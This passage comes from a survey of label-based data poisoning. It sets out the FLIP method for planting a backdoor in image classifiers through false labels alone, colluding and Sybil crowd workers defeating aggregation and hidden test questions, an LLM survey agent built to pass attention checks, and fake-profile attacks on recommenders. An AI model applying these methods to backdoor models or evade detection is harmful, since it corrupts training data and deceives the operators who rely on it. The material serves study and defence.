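When the attacker scatters the 51 changes at random, only about five fall in the interval, where 95 correct labels outnumber them. The other 46 count equally against both thresholds, so they don't help the attacker.

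The last two rows show that the effect also depends on which labels within the interval are changed. Changing the labels just above 0.5 lets 51 spam messages through, and changing those just below 0.6 lets 100 through. The first attack is harder to detect because a threshold of about 0.55 fits every label in the poisoned set. In the second, a threshold of 0.6 conflicts with 49 labels.

Real classifiers use far more than one score, but a false label still tends to have the most effect where there are few correct labels to offset it, just as the dictionary attack affected rare words most.

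### How much false labelling a learner can survive

Since the 1980s, theorists have studied what fraction of labels can be false before learning fails. Their answers range from nearly half to almost none, depending on what they assume the attacker can do.

The mildest model comes from Angluin and Laird, who assumed that noise affects each example independently. A learner can in principle cope with any rate of such noise below one half. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* explains that at one half, the labels are random and carry no information. The closer the rate gets to one half, the more examples the learner needs. If 40% of the labels in the mail example were wrong at random, the correct threshold of 0.5 would disagree with about 400 labels and a threshold of 0.6 with about 420. That gap is small enough that chance could reverse it, but a reversal would be very unlikely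 with 100,000 messages.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, assumed something much worse. With some fixed probability, an adversary replaces an example with anything they like, content as well as label. If the learner may be wrong on at most a share ε of cases, no algorithm can tolerate a malicious error rate of

ε / (1 + ε)

or more, apart from some trivial problems. Their own gloss is that 90% accuracy requires less than about 10% malicious errors. More data doesn't help, and neither does more computing power.

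The proof constructs two cases in which different true rules produce identical data. In the mail example, an attacker could add 100 messages that score between 0.5 and 0.6 and label them "not spam". The interval would then contain 100 labels of each kind. The data would look the same if the true boundary were 0.6 and the attacker had added 100 false "spam" labels, so no learner could tell which boundary was right. The attacker has written 100 of the 1,100 messages, or 9.1%, the share the formula gives for an error of 10%.

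Neither result quite describes an attacker who can only vote. The limit of one half applies to random errors, and this attacker's errors aren't random. Kearns and Li's proof relies on an attacker who can also alter content, which this one can't do. The most important factor is whether the attacker can choose which items to label.

Attackers who can choose which labels to change may need fewer false labels than Kearns and Li's limit suggests. Changing 50 of the 100 labels in the interval creates the same deadlock as adding 100 false messages, because each change removes an honest label as well as adding a false one. The attacker then needs 5% of the labels instead of 9.1% of the messages. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) studied an adversary who sees the whole sample before deciding what to corrupt. This adversary can force an error of about twice the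 corruption rate on any learner that outputs a fixed rule. "Nasty" noise can include altered content, but false labels are enough for this argument.

If the operator assigns items at random, the attacker is much weaker. Someone who controls 51 random labels gets about five in the interval. They would need to control about 510 of the 1,000 labels to get 51 there, which puts the limit back near one half.

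How much an attacker gains by choosing which examples to corrupt depends on the learning problem. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares adversaries who corrupt a random subset of the examples with adversaries who pick the subset. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are problems in which efficient algorithms tolerate a far higher rate of the random kind, by an arbitrarily large factor. This result applies when the examples come from one known distribution, and there is no comparable gap when the algorithm has to work for every distribution. The paper shows that the choice of examples can matter a great deal, but its problems were constructed for the proof, so it doesn't establish that the choice matters this much for a spam filter.

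These limits all concern accuracy on ordinary examples. A learner could meet its accuracy target and still have a backdoor, because honest data may never contain the trigger.

### Planting a backdoor without touching an image

Early attacks on support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible gap, started from a false label. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) copied an example, flipped its label, and then repeatedly adjusted its content in the direction that most increased the classifier's errors. This was not label-only poisoning, because the attacker controlled the content as well as the label.

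Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that false labels alone can plant a backdoor in a model. Researchers already knew that flipped labels could make a model misclassify ordinary images, but they generally believed that a backdoor also needed altered images, since it is hard to see how a model could learn to respond to a trigger it has never encountered. Jha and colleagues tested their method, FLIP, mainly on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. In the main test, the trigger was a faint wave pattern across the picture, and the attacker wanted the model to classify trucks with this pattern as deer.

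The attacker prepares the labels as follows:

1. **Train a reference model with a conventional backdoor.** The attacker adds the wave pattern to copies of all 5,000 truck pictures, labels the copies "deer" and trains a model on them together with the clean data. Nobody else ever receives this model. The attacker saves its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at many points along the way.
2. **Find labels that imitate its training.** Starting from one of the saved points, the attacker takes one training step on the doctored pictures and another on the untouched originals. They then adjust the labels of the originals until the two steps end in nearly the same place. At this stage, a label can be a mixture, such as 70% truck and 30% deer.
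3. **Keep the most useful flips.** The victim accepts only ordinary labels, so the attacker ranks the pictures by how strongly the adjusted label favours a wrong class over the right one. They give the top 1,500, say, that wrong class and leave the rest correct.

In the second step, the attacker minimises

‖θ′ − φ′‖² / ‖θ′ − θ‖²

where θ is the starting set of weights, θ′ the weights after a step on doctored pictures, and φ′ the weights after a step on originals with adjusted labels. If this were zero at every step, the victim's training would reproduce the backdoored model exactly.

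The method works because training examples affect a model only by changing its weights. A batch of plain truck pictures with carefully chosen false labels can shift the weights in nearly the same direction as a batch of trucks with the wave pattern, so the model learns to respond to a pattern that never appeared in its training pictures.

Success is the share of test trucks with the trigger that the model classifies as deer. The table compares FLIP's choices with the same number of trucks picked at random and labelled "deer".

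| False labels | Success with FLIP | Success with random trucks | Accuracy on clean pictures with FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | – | 92.4% |
| 500 | 87.2% | 7.7% | 91.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 16.2% | 90.7% |
| 1,500 | 99.8% | 23.0% | 89.9% |

With 1,500 false labels, or 3% of the total, FLIP lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points. Random flips lowered it nearly as much but succeeded less than a quarter as often. Choosing the trucks that most resembled the trigger succeeded 32% of the time, little better than random choice, so an attacker couldn't pick the right pictures by eye.

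Random flipping eventually reached 95% success, with 5,000 flips. But the training set has only 5,000 trucks, so by then every truck was labelled "deer". The model had presumably stopped recognising trucks, with or without the trigger, which would explain why its overall accuracy had dropped to 83%. If FLIP's whole loss of accuracy also fell on trucks, its model would misread about a quarter of ordinary trucks. That would still be a backdoor, because most trucks without the trigger would get the right label, but an operator who checked accuracy class by class could notice the damage.

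FLIP's success rate varies with the trigger, the network and the dataset. With a trigger that changes only three pixels, 1,500 flipped labels gave a success rate of 30%. The attack reached 70% on VGG-19, a larger type of network, and levelled off at about 57% on a harder dataset with more classes. The attacker doesn't need to know exactly which network the victim will use, since labels designed for one ResNet model worked 98% of the time on another. They worked only 40% of the time when the victim started from a large pretrained model and trained just its last layer. Many developers now build on pretrained models, so the headline figure probably overstates the danger to them.

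Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the main experiment. Over three training runs, flipping 1,500 labels gave an average success rate of 99.7% and reduced clean accuracy from 92.6% to 89.5%. They used the truck labels that Jha and colleagues had released, so this result confirms the labels' effect but doesn't show that someone else could produce them. Better evidence for that comes from three other pairs of classes, for which Dey and Islam generated new labels with the same procedure and got success rates between 94% and 99%.

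Dey and Islam failed to reproduce the result for one trigger, a small black-and-white patch. They got 32.4% success, while Jha and colleagues had reported 99.9%. But they put the patch in one corner of the picture instead of all four, and ran the test only once, so their result doesn't refute the published figure. It does suggest that the attack depends on details of the trigger.

### Which false labels look natural

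Someone could honestly mistake a dog for a cat, but hardly a truck for a deer. Dey and Islam measured this difference using DINOv2, a public image model that had never received the CIFAR-10 labels. The model converts each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures end up close together. If at least half of the pictures nearest to a truck were deer, they counted it as a truck that an attacker could relabel as a deer without the label standing out.

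They found no such trucks. They found 72 pictures for cars relabelled as trucks, 82 for cats relabelled as dogs, and 265 for dogs relabelled as cats. Of the 90 possible pairs, 29 had a count of zero. The counts differ because some classes overlap in appearance and others don't. Plenty of dogs share a pose, a coat or a background with cats, whereas trucks and deer have very little in common. The overlap can also be lopsided. More dogs resemble cats than the reverse, which is why the count is higher for dogs relabelled as cats.

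The count doesn't predict whether the attack works. Trucks relabelled as deer had a count of zero and the highest success of the four pairs Dey and Islam tested. But the count does show how much success the attacker has to give up to stay hidden. When they allowed only flips that passed the nearest-pictures test, success on trucks fell from 99.9% to 0.2%. Success on dogs fell gradually as they made the test stricter. This matters because label audits look for this kind of mismatch.

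Even 265 is far fewer than the 1,500 flips in the full attack, so most of the false labels would look odd to a careful checker whichever pair the attacker chose. The true number of safe flips is somewhat higher, because the count assumes that all the neighbours have correct labels. When an attacker relabels many dogs in the same area, each false label makes the others look more natural.

Spam and legitimate mail are probably hard to tell apart, more like dogs and cats than trucks and deer. One subscriber may welcome a newsletter that another considers spam, so a false vote on it would rarely look suspicious.

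### Getting the right items to label

One objection to FLIP is that its basic form requires an attacker who has all 50,000 pictures before submitting any labels and can change whichever labels they like. An ordinary annotator gets a small batch that someone else has selected.

Jha and colleagues tested part of this objection by giving the attacker a random subset of the pictures while the victim trained on all of them. With 1,500 flipped labels, the attack succeeded 98.5% of the time when the attacker had 80% of the pictures, 92.4% with 60%, 74.1% with 40%, and 21.8% with 20%, which was no better than relabelling random trucks. So the attacker needs a large part of the set, but not all of it.

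The simple mail learner was safe until the attacker controlled about half of the randomly assigned labels, but FLIP did serious damage with 40%. This is probably because a neural network can fit individual labels instead of only learning the majority label in each region, and FLIP exploits the side effects of that fitting.

A smaller subset also makes the attacker easier to catch. Someone who mislabels 1,500 of 20,000 pictures has an error rate of 7.5%, which may not look suspicious on a crowdsourcing platform. But in the full attack, 1,297 of the 1,500 flipped labels were on trucks. If the proportion were similar here, the attacker would mislabel about two thirds of the trucks they saw, and even a brief check of the truck labels would expose them.

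Timing is a further obstacle, which these experiments left out. The attacker can choose the best flips only after running the optimisation over the pictures. This takes less than an hour on a single graphics processor, but an annotator who sees one picture at a time has to label each one before seeing the rest. The annotator could prepare in advance if the pictures came from a public collection. With a company's private photographs, the annotator would have to save the pictures and then get a second chance to label them.

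An outside firm that labels a whole dataset doesn't have this problem, because it receives all the pictures and returns all the labels. The same is true when the labels come from someone else's model. In knowledge distillation, a common technique, a developer trains a "student" model on clean pictures, using a "teacher" model's predictions as the labels. Developers had considered this a defense against backdoors, since the student never receives a doctored picture. Jha and colleagues confirmed that an ordinary backdoor doesn't carry over, as a teacher with 99.9% attack success produced a student with only 0.2%. They then designed the teacher's labels with a version of FLIP that keeps the mixed labels from the second step. The student's attack success rose to 98.7%, and its clean accuracy was 93.0%, compared with 94.4% for the student of the ordinary backdoored teacher.

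People who vote on mail or on a chatbot's answers can often choose what to vote on, so they too avoid the main restriction. A hired annotator on a crowdsourcing platform has the hardest task of these attackers, because the platform usually decides which pictures they label and may ask several other people to label the same ones.

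## Crowdsourced labels: colluding workers, fake workers and automated answers

On a crowdsourcing platform, many workers each label a few items for a small payment. The company that posts the job doesn't know the workers, so it usually buys several labels for each item and combines them, which is called aggregation. It may also hide test questions with known answers among the real ones and dismiss workers who get too many wrong. Both checks work well against careless workers, but less well against workers who coordinate or who all get their answers from the same language model.

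### Majority voting

The simplest way to combine labels is to take the majority. Suppose three honest workers decide whether a message is spam, and each is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. All three are right on 51.2% of messages (0.8³), and exactly two are right on another 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time.

If two colluders who always give the wrong answer join the three honest workers, the correct label needs three of the five votes, so all three honest workers have to be right. Accuracy falls to 51.2%, barely better than chance.

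Two lazy workers who guess at random would do much less harm, lowering accuracy only to 82.4%, because some of their guesses are right. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses "data poisoning" for what malicious workers do, whether they want sabotage or money. Under the definition used here, only the saboteurs are poisoning the data, because workers who guess to get paid faster don't care what the model learns.

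The difference in motive also affects which defenses work. A cheat gives up once cheating takes more effort than honest work, but a saboteur may be willing to label hundreds of items correctly, or even lose money, to get a few false labels accepted.

### Where colluders come from

An attacker could recruit colluding labellers through crowdturfing, which means paying a crowd of real people to do something malicious. The term blends "crowdsourcing" and "astroturfing" (faking grassroots support). *Social Turing Tests* (2012) cites studies that found postings asking crowd workers to send social spam, write fake reviews, manipulate search results and install malware on their own computers.

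One person can also run several Sybil accounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that Litman, a researcher, found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold worker identities for Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. He also found that many apparent bots were people abroad with little English trying to earn money from surveys. These people were cheating for money rather than to sabotage the data, but a saboteur could buy the same accounts.

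Random assignment makes these accounts less useful. If an attacker controls 10% of a large workforce and the platform picks three workers at random for each item, the attacker gets a majority on only about 2.8% of items and can't choose which ones.

Platforms can look for accounts that answer alike. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a method that groups similar workers and uses test questions to identify the Sybil groups, but it warns that an attacker who recognises the test questions can evade detection. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) mentions estimating the probability of collusion from workers' past work on the same tasks.

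### Estimating who is reliable

Majority voting gives every worker equal weight. The Dawid-Skene method, which Miao and colleagues describe as widely adopted, estimates each worker's reliability and the true labels together. It gives each worker a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true label. With two possible labels, the table reduces to two numbers:

- α, the probability that the worker answers "spam" when the message is spam
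- β, the probability that the worker answers "not spam" when it isn't

If these numbers were known, the method could weigh every vote. A "spam" vote multiplies the odds that the message is spam by α / (1 − β), and a "not spam" vote multiplies them by (1 − α) / β. If a worker is right 80% of the time on both kinds of message, a "spam" vote multiplies the odds by 4. If a worker consistently lies and is right only 2% of the time on both kinds, a "spam" vote divides the odds by 49, which makes it strong evidence that the message is legitimate.

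The numbers are unknown at first, so the method alternates between two steps. It estimates the labels from the current estimates for the workers, then re-estimates the workers from those labels, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. The full version keeps a probability for each label. The table shows a simpler version that picks one label per message each round, applied to the three honest workers and two colluders, with equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages.

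| Round | Labels that are correct | Each honest worker's agreement with the labels | Each colluder's agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 51.2% | 71.2% | 48.8% |
| 1 | 89.6% | 84.0% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 80.8% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 100% | 80.0% | 0% |

Even the bad labels from the majority vote agree more with the honest workers than with the colluders. The method uses that gap to improve the labels, which widens the gap. By the end, reversing a colluder's answer always gives the true label, so the final labels are better than they would have been without the colluders.

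The method recovers from the collusion only if the majority vote it starts from is accurate enough. If the honest workers were right only 70% of the time, the majority vote would be right on 34.3% of messages, and its labels would agree with the colluders (65.7%) slightly more than with the honest workers (64.3%). The method would then start by rating the colluders as more reliable. The votes alone could not correct this error, because two perfect workers and three who are right 30% of the time would produce exactly the same pattern of votes.

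### Lying on a few items

An attacker who understands Dawid-Skene will label most messages correctly and lie only about a few. Suppose the two colluders label 1,000 messages, get 980 right and lie about the 20 they care about. Even if the method detected every lie, it would estimate their accuracy at 98%, so each of their votes would change the odds by a factor of 49, and both together by a factor of 2,401. Three honest workers who all agreed would change the odds by a factor of only 64, so the colluders would win on all 20 messages.

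It takes effort for the colluders to be right on 98% of the other messages. If they were right on only 80%, they would still win whenever at least one honest worker made a mistake, which happens on 48.8% of their targets. That is as often as they would win under majority voting, and they would no longer stand out.

Miao and colleagues turned this strategy into an optimisation problem. Their attacker chooses the false workers' labels to maximise

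(number of labels changed) + λ × (sum of α + β over the false workers)

where α and β are the values that Dawid-Skene will estimate for those workers, and λ sets how much the attacker values their good reputation. The solution has false workers agree with everyone else on items whose labels they are unlikely to overturn, and lie where the honest votes are close. Miao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the aggregation method and can read all the honest workers' labels. They call this a worst case, and on a platform that hides workers' answers from each other, the attacker would have to guess which votes are close.

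### Attacks on numerical ratings

Some jobs ask for a number instead of a category, such as how much surprise a text expresses. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, attacked two methods for combining such ratings. Both belong to a family called truth discovery, which gives more weight to workers whose ratings tend to be close to the combined result. Conflict Resolution on Heterogeneous Data (CRH) takes a weighted average and sets each worker's weight to

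*w* = log(*D*(all) / *D*(worker))

where *D*(worker) is the sum of squared distances between the worker's ratings and the combined ratings, and *D*(all) is the same sum over all workers. The Gaussian Truth Model (GTM) instead estimates a variance for each worker and trusts those with a small one.

The attack has two levels. At the lower level, the platform combines the ratings it receives. At the upper level, the attacker looks for false ratings that move the combined results as far as possible. Solving this exactly would take too long, so the attacker alternates between running the aggregation method on the current false ratings and adjusting each one in the direction that increases the error. Every false rating stays between the lowest and highest honest ratings for that item, so it doesn't look like an outlier.

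Fang and colleagues tested this on simulated ratings, weather forecasts and a sentiment dataset in which 38 workers rated 700 texts from −100 to 100. On the sentiment data, making 10% of the workers malicious raised CRH's "average estimation error" to 93.69. Despite its name, this figure is a mean squared error, so it corresponds to a typical shift of about 9.7 points on the 200-point scale. It measures how far the attack moved the combined ratings of 60 targeted texts, not how far those ratings ended up from the truth.

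A shift of 9.7 points is still large for so few false ratings. Ten honest workers rated each text, so the attacker could add only one rating per target. With equal weights, one extra rating would have to be about 107 points from the average of the other ten to move the result that far. The attack has the false workers rate like everyone else on targets it can't move much, which is probably how they gained influence, as Miao and colleagues' attackers did. When 20% of the workers were malicious, CRH gave them higher weights than the honest ones.

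Fang and colleagues proposed two defenses. The *median of weighted averages* sorts the ratings for an item from lowest to highest, divides them into a few groups, takes a weighted average within each group, and uses the median of those averages. A false rating near the top of the honest range ends up in the highest group, where it has little effect on the median. This method requires no knowledge of the attack, but it becomes less effective as the number of malicious workers grows. With 30% malicious workers on the weather data, the mean squared error was 14.57, which is a root-mean-square error of about 3.8 degrees.

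*Influence-based removal* calculates how much the combined ratings would change without each worker, and removes the workers who make the most difference. It reduced the error more than the median did, but the operator has to know that an attack is under way, what the attacker wants and how many workers are malicious. An operator who overestimated that number would remove honest workers, perhaps including a careful one who disagreed with a careless majority.

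The false ratings in these tests came from attacks designed against CRH and GTM, not against the two defenses. An attacker who knew that the platform used the median could target the middle groups, so the defenses would probably do worse against such an attacker than they did in these tests.

### Recognising the hidden test questions

Test questions avoid the problem of judging workers by each other's answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes them as common on crowdsourcing platforms and adapts them to annotating data for language models. They work only if workers can't tell which questions are tests.

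*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) showed how workers could find out which questions are tests by pooling what they see. By default, the platform Figure Eight gave each new worker a quiz of ten test questions, followed by pages with nine real questions and one test question. Workers had to answer at least four test questions and get 70% right. Writing test questions is expensive, so a job with 2,000 real questions might have only 100 of them. If three workers answer each real question, each test question comes up between 14 and 73 times, depending on how many pages each worker completes.

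Colluding workers can exploit that difference with a browser plug-in that turns each question into a short fingerprint and sends it to a shared server. The server counts how often similar fingerprints appear and warns workers about the frequent ones. Nearly identical questions have similar fingerprints, so varying a test question slightly doesn't hide it.

Checco and colleagues simulated this on the logs of two real labelling jobs. They assumed that all workers used the plug-in and answered carefully only when it flagged a question. Average accuracy on the tests stayed above the 70% threshold. Once the server had enough data, workers on the larger job could skip about half the questions. Workers on some versions of the smaller job needed only a fifth of the usual time. But if only 10% of workers colluded, they would save almost no time, because the server would learn too slowly.

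Real workers who tried the plug-in behaved better than the simulated ones. Each of 244 workers did a task with no plug-in, a plug-in that flagged every test question, or one that often failed. With perfect flags, workers spent longer on the flagged questions but didn't neglect the others, and overall accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. However, the workers knew that the people running the task had supplied the plug-in, so they may have behaved better than they otherwise would.

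The countermeasures are expensive or weak. Raising the share of test questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add about 54% to the cost of the job. Always showing the least-used test question made no significant difference. A platform could look for workers who disagree with everyone else on unflagged questions, but colluders could evade this by agreeing to pick the first option every time.

Hidden tests can stop a worker who mislabels most items, but a saboteur who mislabels only a few will usually pass, even without the plug-in. A worker can fail three tests in ten and still pass, so lying on 2% of items is safe even without knowing which questions are tests. FLIP planted a highly reliable backdoor with false labels on only 2% of the pictures.

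### When honest workers are a minority

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) proved in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that a method can recover the truth even when most workers are dishonest, provided the operator also rates a few items.

In their setting, workers rate randomly assigned items, and the operator wants to find the best ones. A fraction α of the workers is reliable (this α is unrelated to Dawid-Skene's), and the rest may collude and may know exactly how the reliable ones behave. The reliable workers roughly agree with each other, so they form one large group with similar ratings. There can be at most 1/α separate groups that large, or five if 20% of workers are reliable. After the workers have finished, the operator rates some random items, checks which group's ratings match, and keeps that group.

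A dishonest majority could copy the reliable workers' ratings but shuffle which item gets which rating. Both groups would then look equally consistent, and the operator would need its own ratings to tell them apart, as with the 70% workers in the Dawid-Skene example.

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the proof requires

1 / (β α³ ε⁴) ratings from each worker and 1 / (β ε²) from the operator

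where β is the fraction of items the operator wants to keep and ε is the acceptable loss in average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither number grows with the size of the workforce, which is the surprising part. But the first can be enormous. To find the best tenth of the items with ε = 0.1 and 20% reliable workers, the formula gives 12.5 million ratings per worker. Steinhardt and colleagues say this bound is probably not optimal. Their result shows that an honest minority can be enough in principle, not that a company could afford to rely on one.

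The proof also assumes that reliable workers make independent errors. That was a fair approximation when people worked alone, but it fails if many of them ask the same language model.

### Workers who answer with language models

Many crowd workers already use these models. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) cites a 2024 sample from Prolific, a platform that recruits people for studies, in which 34.3% said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. In a pilot study reported in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have wanted a translation rather than a chatbot's answer.

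For his own study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), Westwood built a program that uses OpenAI's o4-mini model to complete surveys without human help. It answers as an invented person with a given age, income and education, keeps a record of its earlier answers, and imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program always typed 17.

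*How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed these checks to catch inattentive people, not adaptive attackers. Westwood's experiment shows that such a program can pass them, but it doesn't show how many such programs operate on real platforms.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested 12 ways of detecting AI on 211 people who took a survey in person, then kept the five that rarely flagged humans but often flagged AI. One detected unnatural typing. Others used questions that are easy for a model but hard for a person, or instructions hidden in transparent text that only a program would read. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five tests. Commercial AI agents with a simple prompt failed at least one every time, as did fully autonomous agents with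 an improved version of Westwood's prompt.

Failure rates varied widely among the seven online platforms. On Prolific, 6.0% of participants failed, which was not significantly different from the rate among people tested in person. Among Mechanical Turk workers recruited through the company CloudResearch, 41.0% failed. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers. The tests can also miss people who get help from a chatbot but fill in the survey themselves, which may explain why Prolific's failure rate is so far below the 34.3% who admitted using AI.

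One agent, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on the survey, escaped detection by passing all four tests it attempted. The designer didn't try to evade the fifth, reCAPTCHA, because doing so could violate web browsers' terms and conditions. Each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1, so Zhang and colleagues consider such agents too expensive to earn money. But a saboteur doesn't need to make a profit, and could submit 100 false responses for a net cost of about $520. Getting 100 accounts might be harder, since the platforms with low failure rates seem to have enrolment checks that prevent this.

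Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's paper and two follow-up letters exaggerate the danger and confuse separate risks. PNAS rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Zhang and colleagues' figure for Prolific nevertheless supports the argument, though the figure for Mechanical Turk doesn't. An outside researcher quoted in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* saw the broader challenge as coordinated fraud by humans, some of whom use language models.

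Verasight, which sells survey responses, took Westwood's warning seriously but presented the problem as solvable in *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025). In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 8.6% of Verasight's respondents failed. Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026. It mentioned only a routine assessment in its notice, quoted in PYMNTS's *Amazon Sunsets Crowd-Sourced Work Platform MTurk* (2026), so the closure may have had nothing to do with automated answers.

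According to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk*, AI companies now tend to use specialised vendors, such as Scale AI and Surge AI, that employ vetted experts. Vetting makes Sybil accounts harder to create, but a dishonest vendor could still falsify labels of its choice.

All of this evidence on detection comes from surveys and may not apply to labelling. The most effective test analysed typing, which workers don't do when they choose between "spam" and "not spam".

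### What agreement shows when workers share a model

When three independent workers with 80% accuracy all agree, they are right 98.5% of the time. If all three paste the answer from one model that is also 80% accurate, they agree on every item but are still right only 80% of the time, so the second and third answers add no information.

The next table adds different pairs of workers to the original three honest ones. The last column uses the same simplified version of Dawid-Skene as before.

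| Pair added to three honest workers | Accuracy with majority vote | Accuracy with Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Two independent workers, 80% accurate | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Two workers pasting from one model, 80% accurate | 89.6% | 80.0% |
| Two colluders who always lie | 51.2% | 100% |

Under majority voting, the two workers who share a model add no accuracy, so the company pays for five labels and gets the accuracy of three. With Dawid-Skene, they make the labels worse. The method assumes that workers make independent errors, so it treats the pair's constant agreement as evidence that both are nearly perfect. It soon gives them enough weight to overrule all three honest workers, and the final labels are the model's answers. The method rates the honest workers as unreliable because they disagree with the model on 32% of items. In this example, two well-meaning workers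 using a chatbot damage Dawid-Skene's results more than two workers who deliberately give false labels.

Test questions can reveal the problem if the operator compares workers' mistakes as well as their scores. Two independent workers with 80% accuracy should both be wrong on about 4% of the tests, but two who share a model will both be wrong on 20%. Some overlap above 4% is normal, because people tend to fail the same hard questions. An operator who finds a much larger overlap can count the pair as one vote, which brings accuracy back to 89.6%.

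Shared models also let an attacker get around random assignment. An attacker who has poisoned a model that many workers use doesn't need any accounts on the platform, because those workers will all submit the model's same false answers.

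## Recommenders: fake profiles and manufactured behaviour

Recommenders learn from purchases, plays and star ratings. An operator can check an annotator's label for a photograph by looking at the photograph, but only the customer knows whether five stars is the right rating. An attacker who controls some accounts can therefore create training data that no expert could mark as wrong. In laboratory tests, small numbers of fake accounts have pushed chosen items into real users' recommendations. Prosecutors and regulators have documented fake plays and reviews on real platforms, but their cases were about money and deception and did not address whether the fake activity had changed a recommender.

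### Neighbours and vectors

Most recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's taste from other people's behaviour. The platform keeps a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, as Mao, Wang and colleagues explain in *IndirectAD* (2025). A user-based recommender looks for people whose rows resemble yours and averages their ratings, giving more weight to the closest matches:

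predicted rating = Σ (similarity × rating) / Σ similarity

Suppose three real neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.5 to a reader, gave a novel 2, 2 and 3 stars. The prediction for that reader is 3.5 / 1.5, or 2.33. An attacker then adds two profiles that copy the reader's tastes closely enough to reach a similarity of 0.9, and both give the novel 5 stars. The prediction rises to 12.5 / 3.3, or 3.79.

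| Neighbours the recommender uses | Predicted rating |
|---|---|
| Three real ones | 2.33 |
| Three real ones and two fakes with similarity 0.5, rating 5 | 3.40 |
| Three real ones and two fakes with similarity 0.9, rating 5 | 3.79 |
| Three real ones and two fakes with similarity 0.9, rating 1 | 1.61 |
| Only the closest three, two of them fakes rating 5 | 4.35 or 4.57 |

The last row matters because many systems use only a fixed number of close neighbours, so a good fake profile takes the place of real people in the calculation as well as outvoting those who remain.

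An item-based recommender compares columns instead, and suggests items that the same people tend to choose. Other systems learn a vector, a short list of numbers, for each user and item. They predict a user's score for an item by multiplying the two vectors, and training adjusts the numbers until the scores match the recorded behaviour.

A simplified example with two numbers per vector, one for crime fiction and one for cookery, shows how fake profiles affect such a model. A crime reader has the vector (0.9, 0.1) and a cookbook has (0.1, 0.8), so the cookbook's score for that reader is 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17. The attacker creates accounts that "buy" dozens of crime novels and the cookbook. The novels keep those accounts' vectors close to the crime reader's, so the best way to fit the extra purchase is to move the cookbook's vector. If it ends up at (0.6, 0.5), the cookbook's score for the real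 reader rises to 0.59, although that reader's own history has not changed.

### What makes a profile false

Every rating in a fake profile may be plausible. The profile might rate both crime novels and cookbooks highly, as some real customers do. An honest customer with unusual tastes can look stranger than a carefully made fake. A verified purchase doesn't prove that a profile is genuine, because an attacker can buy the product.

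A profile is fake when someone produced its behaviour to influence the recommender, not because they wanted the item. Most of the evidence for this is outside the ratings table: who controls the account, who paid for the purchase and which other accounts acted at the same time.

Attackers may want *promotion*, which puts an item in more people's recommendations, or *demotion*, which removes an item from recommendations. They may also want *general degradation*, an availability attack that makes everyone's recommendations worse. Most research tests only promotion because, as Yang, Li and colleagues explain in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025), an attacker can demote an item by promoting others above it.

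### Random, average and bandwagon profiles

Researchers call the injection of fake profiles a shilling attack. An early systematic study, Lam and Riedl's *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004), used random and average profiles. Mobasher and colleagues added the bandwagon profile a year later. All three types of profile give the target item an extreme rating but differ in their other ratings.

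| Profile | Ratings besides the target | What the attacker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random items, rated near the average for the whole site | The site-wide average and spread |
| Average | Random items, each rated near its own average | The average rating of each item |
| Bandwagon | Top ratings for a few bestsellers, plus random items | Which items are popular |

The random items, called fillers, make the account look ordinary. The bestsellers in a bandwagon profile make it similar to many real users. Shops publish bestseller lists and average ratings, so an attacker can build these profiles without inside knowledge.

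These profiles work mainly against user-based recommenders, according to Yang and colleagues. Results against newer models are mixed. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), Xie, Yang and colleagues added 1% fake users to MovieLens-1M, a public set of film ratings, and measured the share of real users who had at least one of five target films in their top 20. Random profiles raised that share from 6.14% to 6.20%, far less than the variation between repeated runs. But in Yang and colleagues' tests on Amazon musical instrument data, random profiles put the target in the top ten for 26.5% of users.

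Much of the difference probably comes from the size of the datasets. The musical instruments dataset contains 10,261 reviews of 900 products, about 11 each. With the default attack of 3% fake users, 43 fake accounts rated the target, almost four times the number of real reviewers for an average product. In the MovieLens test, there were about 60 fake users and an average of 70 real interactions per film. Poisoning rates are measured against all users, but the number of real ratings an item already has is likely to matter more when an attack targets that item.

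### Fake co-visits

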